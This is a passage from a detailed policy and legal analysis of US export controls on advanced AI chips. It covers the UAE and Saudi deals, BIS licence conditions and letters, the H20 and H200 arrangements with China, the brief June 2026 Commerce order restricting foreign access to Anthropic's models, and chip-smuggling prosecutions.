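| Limit the campus's computing power to US hyperscalers and approved providers | The UAE and the United States | One sentence in a press release | The United States could withhold further chips |
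| Align national security rules and prevent diversion | The UAE | A White House summary | The United States could withhold further chips |
| Fund US data centres that match those in the UAE | The UAE | A White House summary | The governments have announced no penalty |
| Allow imports of 500,000 chips a year | The United States | Press reports from unnamed sources | Unknown |
| Protect US technology from foreign influence | Saudi Arabia | One sentence in a White House summary | The United States could withhold further chips |
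| Meet security and reporting requirements | G42 and Humain | A general description | BIS could revoke the licence and penalise the company |

### Can the safeguards work if nobody can read them?

The administration's case depends largely on who runs the data centres. Lutnick said that American companies would operate the ones in the UAE and sell American-managed cloud services across the region. This is a real safeguard, because a large American cloud company has to obey US export law, has valuable government business to lose, and would have staff on site who could notice missing servers.

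Supporters also point to the UAE's record. According to UAE Perspectives, a website that promotes the country's position, the UAE already operates advanced American weapons and runs a civil nuclear programme under strict safeguards. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) says the November approvals set a regulatory precedent for future AI partnerships. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, says the two partnerships could become prototypes if the governments implement them effectively, and warns that China's progress in chips and cloud services leaves limited time.

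The pace of deliveries also gives the United States leverage. G42 wants far more than 35,000 chips, so it has a strong reason to follow the rules while it waits for the rest. But this works only if American officials detect a breach and are willing to act on it, even though doing so could put a $1.4 trillion investment pledge at risk.

Some critics object to putting the chips in the Gulf at all. The National (2025) reported that Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, worried that China could gain access to the technology and called the plan "a major unforced error" that would be hard to reverse. The newspaper presented the UAE's pledge to invest in American data centres as an answer to such concerns, but that spending does not make chips in Abu Dhabi more secure.

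Even people who accept the basic bargain have reason to worry about the secrecy. The argument that relies on American operators is hard to reconcile with the November licences, which let G42 and Humain buy chips themselves. G42 is building the campus's first gigawatt for OpenAI and said the approval would speed up that project (G42 (2025)), so an American company may well use many of the chips. But Commerce has not said how many, or what G42 may do with the rest. The department's original promise also covered "approved" providers, which could include Emirati companies.

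Some of the secrecy is justified, because detailed security plans could help smugglers and licence applications contain commercial information. Those reasons are weaker for the general requirements, such as who may rent the chips, how often a company must report and whether American inspectors can visit. The AI Diffusion Rule and the UAE rule of July 2026 both made security requirements for data centres public. Without the text of the conditions, Congress can't tell whether BIS has dropped any of them since November 2025, as it has dropped conditions from other licences.

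## What safeguards can Commerce impose without a rule?

When a company needs an export licence, the Commerce Department can ask for almost any safeguard, because it can refuse the licence. If no licence is needed, Commerce has much less leverage, but it can create a licence requirement by letter, explain how it reads the existing rules, or ask the company for promises.

The imaginary sale of 1,000 H200 chips to a private data centre in Abu Dhabi in August 2026 shows how these methods differ. Suppose officials want the data centre to report every chip's location each quarter and to refuse customers headquartered in China, including those that would only use the chips over the internet. The law behind each method is in ECRA (sections numbered in the 4800s in the U.S. Code) or the EAR (sections numbered in the 700s).

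### Licence conditions

Most of Commerce's powers come from the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* and the section after it. Section 4813(a)(5) lets the department attach conditions to a licence and apply them to American and foreign companies, so BIS could write both requirements into the licence for the Abu Dhabi sale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would issue that licence to the American server maker. Section 750.7(d) of the bureau's *Part 750* makes the server maker responsible for every condition except those BIS directs at someone else, and BIS would direct these two at the data centre. BIS can also require the seller to collect a written acknowledgement of the conditions, so that the buyer cannot easily claim later that it did not know about them.

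Conditions are most useful for things the regulations do not already require. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is removing conditions that only repeat the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), according to its *Standard License Condition FAQs*. A ban on reselling the chips to China would be one such condition. But in August 2026 the EAR did not require quarterly location reports or generally stop a foreign data centre from renting computing power to a Chinese company. BIS could require the reports and prohibit the rentals through license conditions because the data centre wanted the chips enough to accept them.

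The law allows serious penalties. Under section 4819 of the U.S. Code, *Penalties*, failing to file a report that a licence requires is itself a violation. Commerce can impose a civil fine of up to $300,000 (before inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the 1,000 chips cost $30 million, the limit would be $60 million. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

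Collecting a fine from a company in Abu Dhabi with no American assets would be difficult. BIS can subpoena records and enforce the subpoenas in US courts, but that also works better against companies with a presence in the United States. Refusing further licences would probably hurt the data centre more, since it will need to replace failed chips and will want newer ones. Revoking the existing licence would stop later shipments but would not bring back chips that have already arrived.

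Conditions can also end without anyone deciding to end them. Under section 750.7(i), they stop binding the exporter and the foreign buyer once the same goods could be exported without a licence. If BIS later put the Abu Dhabi company on its list of approved UAE recipients, the quarterly reports and the ban on Chinese customers would lapse unless BIS wrote them into the approval. According to the Federal Register, the UAE rule of July 2026 let two UAE-based AI companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Any conditions on chips they had received earlier may have lapsed as a result.

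### "Is informed" letters

Section 4813(a)(15) lets Commerce tell a company individually that it needs a licence. The EAR repeat this power in several places. An important one for AI chips is section 744.23(b), in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Under that section, BIS can give this notice when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that a shipment will end up in certain uses, such as a supercomputer in China. A senior official can give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days.

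A letter of this kind only imposes a licence requirement. The Abu Dhabi sale already needed a licence, so a letter would have added nothing. If the data centre had been in Portugal, where BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for most buyers, a letter to the server maker could have imposed one. BIS could then have attached the two safeguards to the licence.

The letter would bind only the company that received it, so a rival server maker could keep selling to the same data centre until BIS wrote to it too. The legal test might also be a problem. It fits a fear that someone will smuggle the chips to China, but less so a case where a Chinese company would only rent them remotely, because the chips would stay in Portugal and still belong to the data centre.

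According to Just Security, a national security law site, the government does not publish these letters, and they often come before broader public restrictions. BIS can thus use a letter to stop a worrying shipment while it prepares a rule. David Feith, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, is more critical of letters that are not followed by public action. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026), he noted that Commerce had reportedly sent quiet letters to restrict sales to one Chinese chip factory, and he called this no substitute for adding companies to the Entity List. The factory can still try suppliers that have not received a letter, whereas a public listing warns every supplier in the world.

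### Advisory opinions

A company can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an advisory opinion under section 748.3 on whether a sale needs a licence and whether BIS would be likely to grant one. The company describes the goods, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS has 30 days to answer. The opinion does not commit BIS to granting a licence. According to its *Advisory Opinions*, BIS publishes some opinions that may interest other exporters, and it removes identifying details from some of the published opinions.

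BIS could not use an opinion to make the Abu Dhabi data centre report anything. At most, it could tell the server maker that an application with both safeguards would have a better chance of approval. There would be no penalty for ignoring that advice, although there would be one for lying to BIS when requesting it.

### Approvals of named users

In the UAE, however, a company can use the advisory opinion procedure to ask BIS for approval to receive AI chips without a licence. BIS considers the company's ability to follow the rules and its record of doing so, and adds approved companies to a published list, supplement 8 to part 740 of the EAR. Approval can come with terms. For example, the two UAE-based AI companies on the list must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to stay on it.

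The closest published match to the hypothetical requirement was the Data Center Validated End User programme, in section 748.15, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed in November 2026. An approved operator had to send BIS an inventory of its chips twice a year and allow American officials to visit. An operator approved for a single country also had to list its current customers. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy had to approve an operator unanimously but could remove one by majority.

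The programme was less strict about Chinese customers than the hypothetical requirement. An operator could not transfer chips to a company headquartered in China or support the Chinese military, and it needed permission to train the most advanced models for companies from outside a group of close allies. But the programme did not stop it from renting chips to ordinary Chinese companies to run finished models. An official who wanted the Abu Dhabi company to turn away every Chinese customer would have had to ask for more than the programme required.

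### Guidance

Section 4812(b)(7) lists guidance among the means of enforcing export controls. Guidance is public and addressed to everyone, but it can only explain duties that already exist. BIS could not use it to order quarterly reports, but it could announce that it would look more favourably on applications from data centres that send them. Many operators would probably then start sending them.

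BIS can replace guidance overnight, and a company that ignores it faces a penalty only if the company also breaks the underlying regulation. But clear guidance makes it harder for an exporter to plead ignorance, which matters because a criminal conviction requires wilful conduct.

### Promises by companies

ECRA has no section on negotiated promises. The closest is section 4813(a)(16), which allows any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit. How far Commerce can enforce a promise depends mainly on where the company makes it. If the Abu Dhabi company promised in a press release to refuse Chinese customers and then accepted one, Commerce could do little under ECRA.

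A promise to Commerce in a licence application is stronger. Under section 4819(a)(3), the statement remains in effect after the company makes it, and the company must tell Commerce in writing as soon as it learns that a material fact or intention has changed or may change. If the data centre's operator decided to serve Chinese customers after all and didn't report the change, it would break the law. Reporting it would satisfy this provision, and BIS would then have to decide whether to revoke the licence. Under a licence condition, serving those customers would be a violation whether or not BIS knew about it.

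Commerce could argue that it can require the location reports without a bargain. Section 4813(a)(8) lets it require information from American and foreign persons when it needs that information to carry out ECRA, and the chips remain subject to the EAR after they reach Abu Dhabi. Commerce has no equally direct power to make a foreign company turn away customers.

| Instrument and legal basis | Whom it binds | Is it public? | What backs it | How it changes | Use in Abu Dhabi |
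|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence condition: 4813(a)(5), 750.7 | The seller, and the buyer for conditions directed at it | No | Fines, prison, loss of the licence | BIS revises it without notice, or it lapses when the goods no longer need a licence | Can require both safeguards |
| "Is informed" letter: 4813(a)(15), 744.23(b) | Companies that receive it | Only if someone discloses it | The same penalties, for shipping without a licence | Commerce sends another letter | Can only create the need for a licence |
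| Advisory opinion: 748.3 | Nobody | BIS publishes a selection | Penalties for lying in the request | BIS gives a new opinion | Can only advise |
| Approval of a named user: 748.15 until November 2026, supplement 8 to part 740 | The approved company and its suppliers | BIS publishes the names and general terms | Loss of approval, and penalties for violations | BIS amends the list | Can make both safeguards terms of approval |
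| Guidance: 4812(b)(7) | Nobody, beyond the existing rules | Yes | Penalties for breaking the underlying rule | BIS publishes a new statement | Can encourage both safeguards |
| Company promise: 4813(a)(16) | The company, if it made the promise to Commerce | Only if someone discloses it | Penalties for false statements and for hiding a change of plan | The company and Commerce renegotiate | Can record both safeguards, with less force than a condition |

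### How much does a formal rule add?

Most federal agencies cannot choose as freely as Commerce between a letter and a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite public comment, and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. People harmed by an agency's decision can also ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. An agency that tried to regulate a whole industry through private letters would probably lose in court.

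ECRA exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821(a), the Act's requirements for rulemaking and hearings (5 U.S.C. 553 to 559) and its provisions on court review (5 U.S.C. 701 to 706) do not apply. A company still has the right to a hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty, but BIS can order it to stop shipping without holding a hearing first.

Courts can still hear claims that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but such claims are hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the Entity Listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company was unlikely to show that Commerce had clearly violated ECRA.

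A rule and a letter therefore differ less in export control than in most fields. BIS could issue a rule requiring quarterly reports from every data centre in the Gulf without asking for public comment, and that rule would be nearly as safe from court challenge as a letter. This weakens the argument that a rule would give the public a say in the safeguards.

Publication is the main difference that remains. The exemption in section 4821 does not cover section 552 of Title 5, the Freedom of Information Act, which also requires agencies to publish rules that apply generally. An agency usually cannot hold an unpublished rule against someone who has not had actual notice of it. BIS can bind Nvidia by letter because the letter gives Nvidia actual notice, but it has to publish a requirement to bind exporters it has never written to.

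Section 4821(c) requires the executive to notify Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs in advance of any proposed change to the EAR and explain the reasons. ECRA does not require the same notice for an individual letter or licence condition, so the committees may first learn of one from the press.

Published rules also make it easier to treat companies equally. If BIS negotiated separately with ten Gulf data centres, one might have to report every quarter and another once a year, and neither could find out what its competitor had agreed to. A rule can still set different requirements for different kinds of operator, which makes sense because a site run by Microsoft presents different risks from one run by a new company with unknown investors. Everyone can then see whether BIS applies the requirements consistently.

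Rules should also last longer than letters. BIS mostly stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but officials could still fall back on it in the UAE's case. Once a letter is withdrawn, officials have nothing comparable to enforce.

### The H20 and the 15 percent share

The H20 was weak enough to fall outside the published rules but still useful to Chinese companies. Feith points to its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data, which makes it suitable for running AI models on a large scale. Commerce could have published a lower threshold, but it told Nvidia about the restriction privately instead.

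On 9 April 2025, the government notified Nvidia that it would need a licence to send H20s to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Section 744.23(b) allows individual notices for that risk, among others. Nvidia disclosed the notice to investors on 15 April. It took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use. AMD also needed a licence for a similar chip, the MI308.

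In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licences after all. Commerce did not need to repeal anything, because the letter had only required a licence. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in China, and said he had first asked for 20 percent.

Critics objected that the share broke the bans on licence fees and export taxes. The fee ban, in section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code, covers any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application. That month, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Commerce was still working out the arrangement's legality and mechanics.

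The government could argue that the companies volunteered the money and would owe it on their sales, whereas the ban covers charges for handling an application. But Trump described the share as his price for approving the sales, so it is hard to separate from the applications. The words "in connection with" are also broad enough to cover more than a processing charge.

A court may never settle the question. Nvidia and AMD wanted the licences and had little reason to sue, and ECRA blocks the usual way for anyone else to do so. The payments were also delayed. At the end of August, Nvidia said it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences and that the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment. China had meanwhile told its companies not to buy the chip, according to Khawam. The administration later chose a tariff instead for the H200.

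The episode shows how much Commerce can obtain once a company needs its permission. Officials could have used the same leverage to require regular reports on where the chips were and who was using them. Licence conditions are private, so they may have done so, but the payment was the only term that got much public attention.

### The letter to Anthropic

The June 2026 case concerned AI models, but Commerce used the same kind of letter. On 12 June, the AI company Anthropic received an order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person could access them (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because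 US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export.

Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for every customer. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter. About two weeks later, Commerce sent another letter that let named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use the technology without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Lutnick withdrew the requirement completely in a further letter on 30 June, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Commerce had imposed, narrowed and cancelled a worldwide control in 18 days without amending the EAR.

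Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the power to do this. Rozenshtein found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raised more doubts. Commerce had cited section 744.22, which deals with military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered foreigners from everywhere. The letter did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible. Commerce also relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. That provision seems a better fit because it does not depend on who the user is.

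At a House Foreign Affairs hearing on 14 July, Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He explained that Commerce needs formal approval from State, Defense and Energy for a licence but not for such letters (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision was based on the government's assessment of the risks, and that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for assessing models.

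ECRA gives him some support. Section 4813(a) tells the commerce secretary to consult the other departments when setting up a process for individual notices, but it does not clearly require consultation on each one. If Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve a single foreign customer, three other departments would have had the right to review the application. Oddly, Commerce could impose the licence requirement on all of Anthropic's foreign customers, and later remove it, without consulting those departments.

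The best argument for this arrangement is that it is fast. If a newly released model posed a serious threat, a review lasting weeks would come too late. Commerce could still put an expiry date on a letter, or consult the other departments soon after sending it. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

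Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation meant more national security. But when asked, he said he expected the administration to publish industry-wide rules for evaluating advanced models, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). He also said AI companies now knew BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate with the government before release. The letter bound only Anthropic, but Kessler expected its competitors to take notice.

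## Do published rules contain stronger safeguards?

A formal rule does not always protect chips better than a private deal would, although people who call for one usually expect it to. For example, two rules that BIS published in 2026 made advanced chips easier to export. The January rule made H200 sales to China possible, with a long list of public conditions. The July rule let named organisations in the UAE receive chips without a licence and set very few conditions on how they use them.

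### The H200 rule

Before 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send H200s to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse a licence unless the exporter persuaded it to make an exception. Since then, BIS has judged each application on its merits. Exporters still need a licence, and BIS can still refuse one. But companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval, and BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

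A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is less than 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies, so BIS probably chose the limits to fit it. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 exceeds both.

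BIS's summary of the rule also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The rule's operative paragraph contains only the two technical limits, so a newer chip that falls below them might qualify.

The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a seller ships to China directly from a factory in Taiwan, or if the chips are for a Chinese company's data centre in another country. Under the written rules, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

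### The cap and the other conditions

The exporter's certification has nine parts, the best known of which is a cap on quantity. For each chip model, the total computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received since the model went on sale.

The count starts at launch, so Nvidia can include H200s it sold before the rule existed. Its allowance grows with every further American sale. A chip designed only for China would have no allowance because it would have no American sales. Outside analysts estimated that the cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, which implies American purchases of about 1.8 million.

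The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order. Those sales may not divert factory capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced generation meant for American users.

An independent laboratory must then test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory picks the sample itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale.

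The remaining conditions concern the customer:

- The chips must not be for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no company on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
- The exporter must describe the data centre's physical security and how its operator checks the identity of its own clients.
- The exporter must list any clients who will rent the chips over the internet and are based in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or belong to companies based there.
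- An operator that rents out computing power may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not cover, unless BIS agrees.

These terms are far more specific than anything the governments published about the Gulf agreements.

### Can BIS check them?

The researchers Egan and Sanders, and separately McGuire, objected that the conditions cannot be verified. This objection is weaker for the cap and the laboratory tests. Nvidia has records of its U.S. sales, and BIS can demand them. If the figures were false, Nvidia, an American company with a lot to lose, would face penalties under ECRA.

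The condition on factory capacity is much harder to check because it depends on what TSMC would have made if Nvidia had not ordered chips for China, which nobody can observe. A chipmaker could probably make a plausible argument that the capacity would have gone to something else.

The objection is strongest for the conditions on the customer, because Nvidia depends largely on what the customer tells it. A Chinese cloud company could list its clients honestly and then take on new ones, or a client could conceal its work for the Chinese military. The exporter would have to tell Commerce if it learned of a material change, but it might never learn of one. The rule does not require anyone to track the chips or inspect the data centre after delivery. BIS promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certification, by whatever methods it considers appropriate. BIS could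 make inspections a condition of a licence, but it would need the Chinese government's cooperation to carry them out.

The administration's defence concerns the overall balance between the United States and China more than any single data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The cap can help with that even if officials never learn who uses a particular chip. American companies can also buy Blackwells, which the rule does not open to China. Supporters can also cite David Sacks's argument about leverage over Chinese AI.

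This is a reasonable case for a cap, but a weak one for setting it at half of American purchases. The cap doesn't account for the chips that China makes itself, smuggles in or rents abroad. The argument also does little to reduce the worry about military use, since even a small share of 900,000 chips would be enough for many military projects.

### What Nvidia sold

Beijing limited deliveries more than the cap did. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that in mid-July 2026 a wider group of Chinese buyers had American licences, but deliveries were still negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, when China began granting import licences case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

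James also reported that the American licences were understood to allow each of the two companies up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. If BIS did license chips for their data centres abroad, it did so even though the January rule kept a presumption of denial for such sales.

At the end of August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). In its third quarter it then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg report. At $30,000 each, the price assumed for the Abu Dhabi example, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the estimated allowance.

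On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. Nvidia also left the chips out of its forecast, so it entered December expecting no licensed sales of them, although the January rule was still in force.

Beijing had already been refusing most H200 deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told the outlet that China was refusing them because it would rather build demand for its own chip industry. The low sales are therefore poor evidence that the American conditions worked. The cap would have allowed more than ten times as many chips as were sold if Beijing had welcomed them.

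The 25 percent tariff probably explains why the chips have to be shipped from the United States. Technopolis News reports that factories in Taiwan make the chips and that the arrangement routed them through the United States so that the government could collect the tariff. The laboratory can test them while they are there. On $2.4 billion of sales, the tariff would be about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price. The January rule does not mention the tariff.

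### The UAE rule

BIS kept the licence requirement for China and added conditions to it. For the UAE it removed the requirement for selected recipients.

The move to Group A:5 affects more than chips, because exporters to A:5 countries can use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, which covers many military and dual-use goods. BIS justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's export control system and its military and commercial ties with the United States. But BIS did not give the UAE all the usual benefits. Only approved recipients there can use the exception, as with licence-free AI chips.

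The approved recipients, which the Federal Register lists in supplement 8, fall into three categories:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive chips and use the wider exception. State-owned companies and government contractors do not share this approval.
- G42 and Core42, its cloud-computing company, can receive chips but cannot use the wider exception. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise.
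- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI can do both, as can their subsidiaries. Their approval has no expiry date.

The final recipient and every end user of the chips must be on the list. For example, G42 could not buy 1,000 H200s and pass them to the unapproved Abu Dhabi data centre without a licence.

### What is a "U.S. company"?

The preamble contains the condition that G42 and Core42 "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, but BIS did not define the phrase. G42 might satisfy the condition by registering a company in Delaware, moving its headquarters, or selling a majority of its shares to Americans.

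The choice matters a great deal for security because registering in Delaware could leave the same people in control of the same data centres. American ownership would give Washington more oversight, and Emirati officials have reportedly promised that US investors will own most of G42, according to Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

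The list itself does not contain the condition. It has only the expiry date and the proviso about a further notice. BIS could therefore extend the approval even if G42's ownership had not changed, or let it lapse after G42 had done everything it promised.

### Joining the list

Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company and, if the secretary approves, to start adding it.

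The procedure does not name the Departments of Defense and Energy, so the rule gives them less say over a company's permanent access to chips than they would have over a single licensed shipment. It also sets no minimum security standard for approval.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, is not on the list. Instead, BIS wrote in the preamble that it "intends to favorably review" applications to send MGX semiconductors and servers. MGX's suppliers still need licences, so BIS can attach conditions to those licences. But BIS has weakened its bargaining position by signalling that it wants to approve the sales.

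### Which protections remain in the UAE?

A place on the list does not override part 744 of the EAR, which restricts particular uses and users. According to the law firm Covington, a supplier would still need a licence to send chips to a company in the UAE headquartered in China. The supplier would also need one if it knew, or had reason to know, that a listed recipient would train AI models for a Chinese company for use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Entity List, also in part 744, continues to apply.

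Since 2009, BIS had taken the position that providing computing power over the internet is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The general rules therefore did not stop G42 from renting computing power to ordinary Chinese companies, such as an online retailer, between July and mid-November 2026.

One published rule removed safeguards that unpublished licences had contained. Leber and colleagues write that Commerce had used licences to limit Chinese companies' remote access to data centres in the UAE, and that these limits ended when the licences no longer applied. They say the same about the security conditions on earlier shipments.

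Leber and colleagues also warn that G42 can now buy millions of chips, and that the United States will have less visibility and legal authority if someone tries to steal model weights from Gulf data centres. They write that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return. Members of Congress sent a letter about the rule in August.

Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an obvious interest in the rule, but his argument has some support. Eight of the ten companies on the list are American, and the United States can easily punish them. BIS also has export-control staff in the UAE who work with the local authorities, although they must watch for diversion of all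 sensitive products, not just AI chips.

### What the UAE rule leaves out

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips, although press reports about the 2025 framework mentioned 500,000 a year. It does not require recipients to report where the chips are, let inspectors in, or protect model weights. BIS left the address column blank for G42 and Core42 and approved them to receive chips anywhere in the UAE.

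BIS wrote that the UAE would get its chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but included nothing to ensure this. A company selling H200s to China has to show that American customers will not wait longer for theirs, but there is no such requirement for selling far better chips to G42.

The drafting also left the scope of the licence exemption unclear. BIS wrote the exemption into the paragraph on less powerful AI chips but did not amend the paragraph on the most powerful ones, which contained the worldwide requirement that BIS was only partly enforcing. Covington inferred from the preamble that the exemption was meant to cover both. That is very likely right, since the list refers to both paragraphs, but exporters of the most powerful chips had to rely on BIS's explanation.

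### The November rule closes part of the gap

The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls on remote access in a third rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The rule requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau.

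According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a total TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, so the imaginary data centre in Abu Dhabi could rent 700 of its 1,000 chips to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold, unless it shared its workload with linked sites. The control also covers later changes in use, so operators cannot avoid it by waiting until the chips arrive.

A published rule can add safeguards when the government wants it to. BIS put the new control in part 744, which a place on the UAE list has never overridden, so the control should also apply to G42 and Core42. It restores some of what the July rule took away and covers thousands of operators that BIS could hardly have negotiated with individually.

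### The January and July rules compared

| | H200s for China, January 2026 | Chips for the UAE, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Needed for every buyer | Not needed for listed recipients |
| Quantity limit | Half of US sales of the same chip | None |
| Verification | A laboratory tests samples before export, and the exporter certifies facts about the customer | BIS assesses a company before listing it, and the rule requires no later checks |
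| What the public can read | The conditions, but not the licences, buyers or quantities | The names of approved companies, but not the number of chips they receive |
| How BIS can reverse it | Refuse or revoke licences, or amend the rule | Amend the list, or let the approval of G42 and Core42 expire |

The January rule is stronger on paper in the first three respects. This makes some sense, because BIS considers China a much greater risk than the UAE. But it also means that protection depends much more on what BIS chose to write than on whether it published a rule.

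Publication did make both policies easier to criticise. Analysts could estimate how many chips the cap would allow, and lawyers could find the flaw in the UAE exemption. Nobody outside the government and the companies could examine G42's November 2025 licence in the same way. But a reader of the published text can learn only which conditions an H200 exporter must meet, not whether BIS accepted a weak answer about one of them.

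Only rules classed as "significant" under the executive order on regulatory review must go through a full review by the White House regulatory office. The January rule was classed as significant, but the UAE rule, which had fewer safeguards, was not, so it did not require a full review.

BIS can stop H200 sales by refusing new applications or revoking existing licences, without repealing the January rule. It can also disqualify a testing laboratory, which suspends case-by-case review for exporters that use that laboratory until they find another. One bill in Congress would cancel H200 licences.

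Reversing the UAE's treatment would be more awkward. BIS would have to remove a company from a public list or write to its suppliers to impose a new licence requirement, and either step would probably offend a government that Washington had just rewarded. Ending the treatment of G42 and Core42 would be easier, because BIS could do so by taking no action before the April 2027 deadline. Leber and colleagues think the whole upgrade could be vulnerable if relationships in the region shift or leadership in Washington changes. But by then the UAE may have a large stock of chips that it received without a licence, so BIS would have no licence to revoke.

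## Do deals without a rule help chips reach China?

When Trump toured the Gulf in May 2025, the House Select Committee on China wrote on Twitter that his chip deals "present a vulnerability for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to exploit", according to Chow's *Trump is Rewriting How the U.S. Treats AI Chip Exports*. Fox News (2025) reported that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" and wanted safeguards in place before more agreements went ahead.

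Put in full, the critics' argument has four steps:

1. Chinese buyers who cannot get advanced chips directly look for them in other countries.
2. The deals put many more chips in those countries.
3. Without a general rule, each deal has its own safeguards, and outsiders cannot check them.
4. More chips therefore reach China than would if a general rule were in force.

Chinese demand for chips held abroad is well documented, but the biggest recent cases involve Southeast Asia rather than the Gulf. The lack of a rule left a gap in Southeast Asia, but slow enforcement probably mattered more in the best-known case, which involves the Singapore company Megaspeed.

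### What the prosecutions show

In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. Prosecutors accuse them of smuggling chips worth billions of dollars.

Most of that value may come from one case. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that his agents had helped get three people indicted over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. In a smaller case, the Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million in chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

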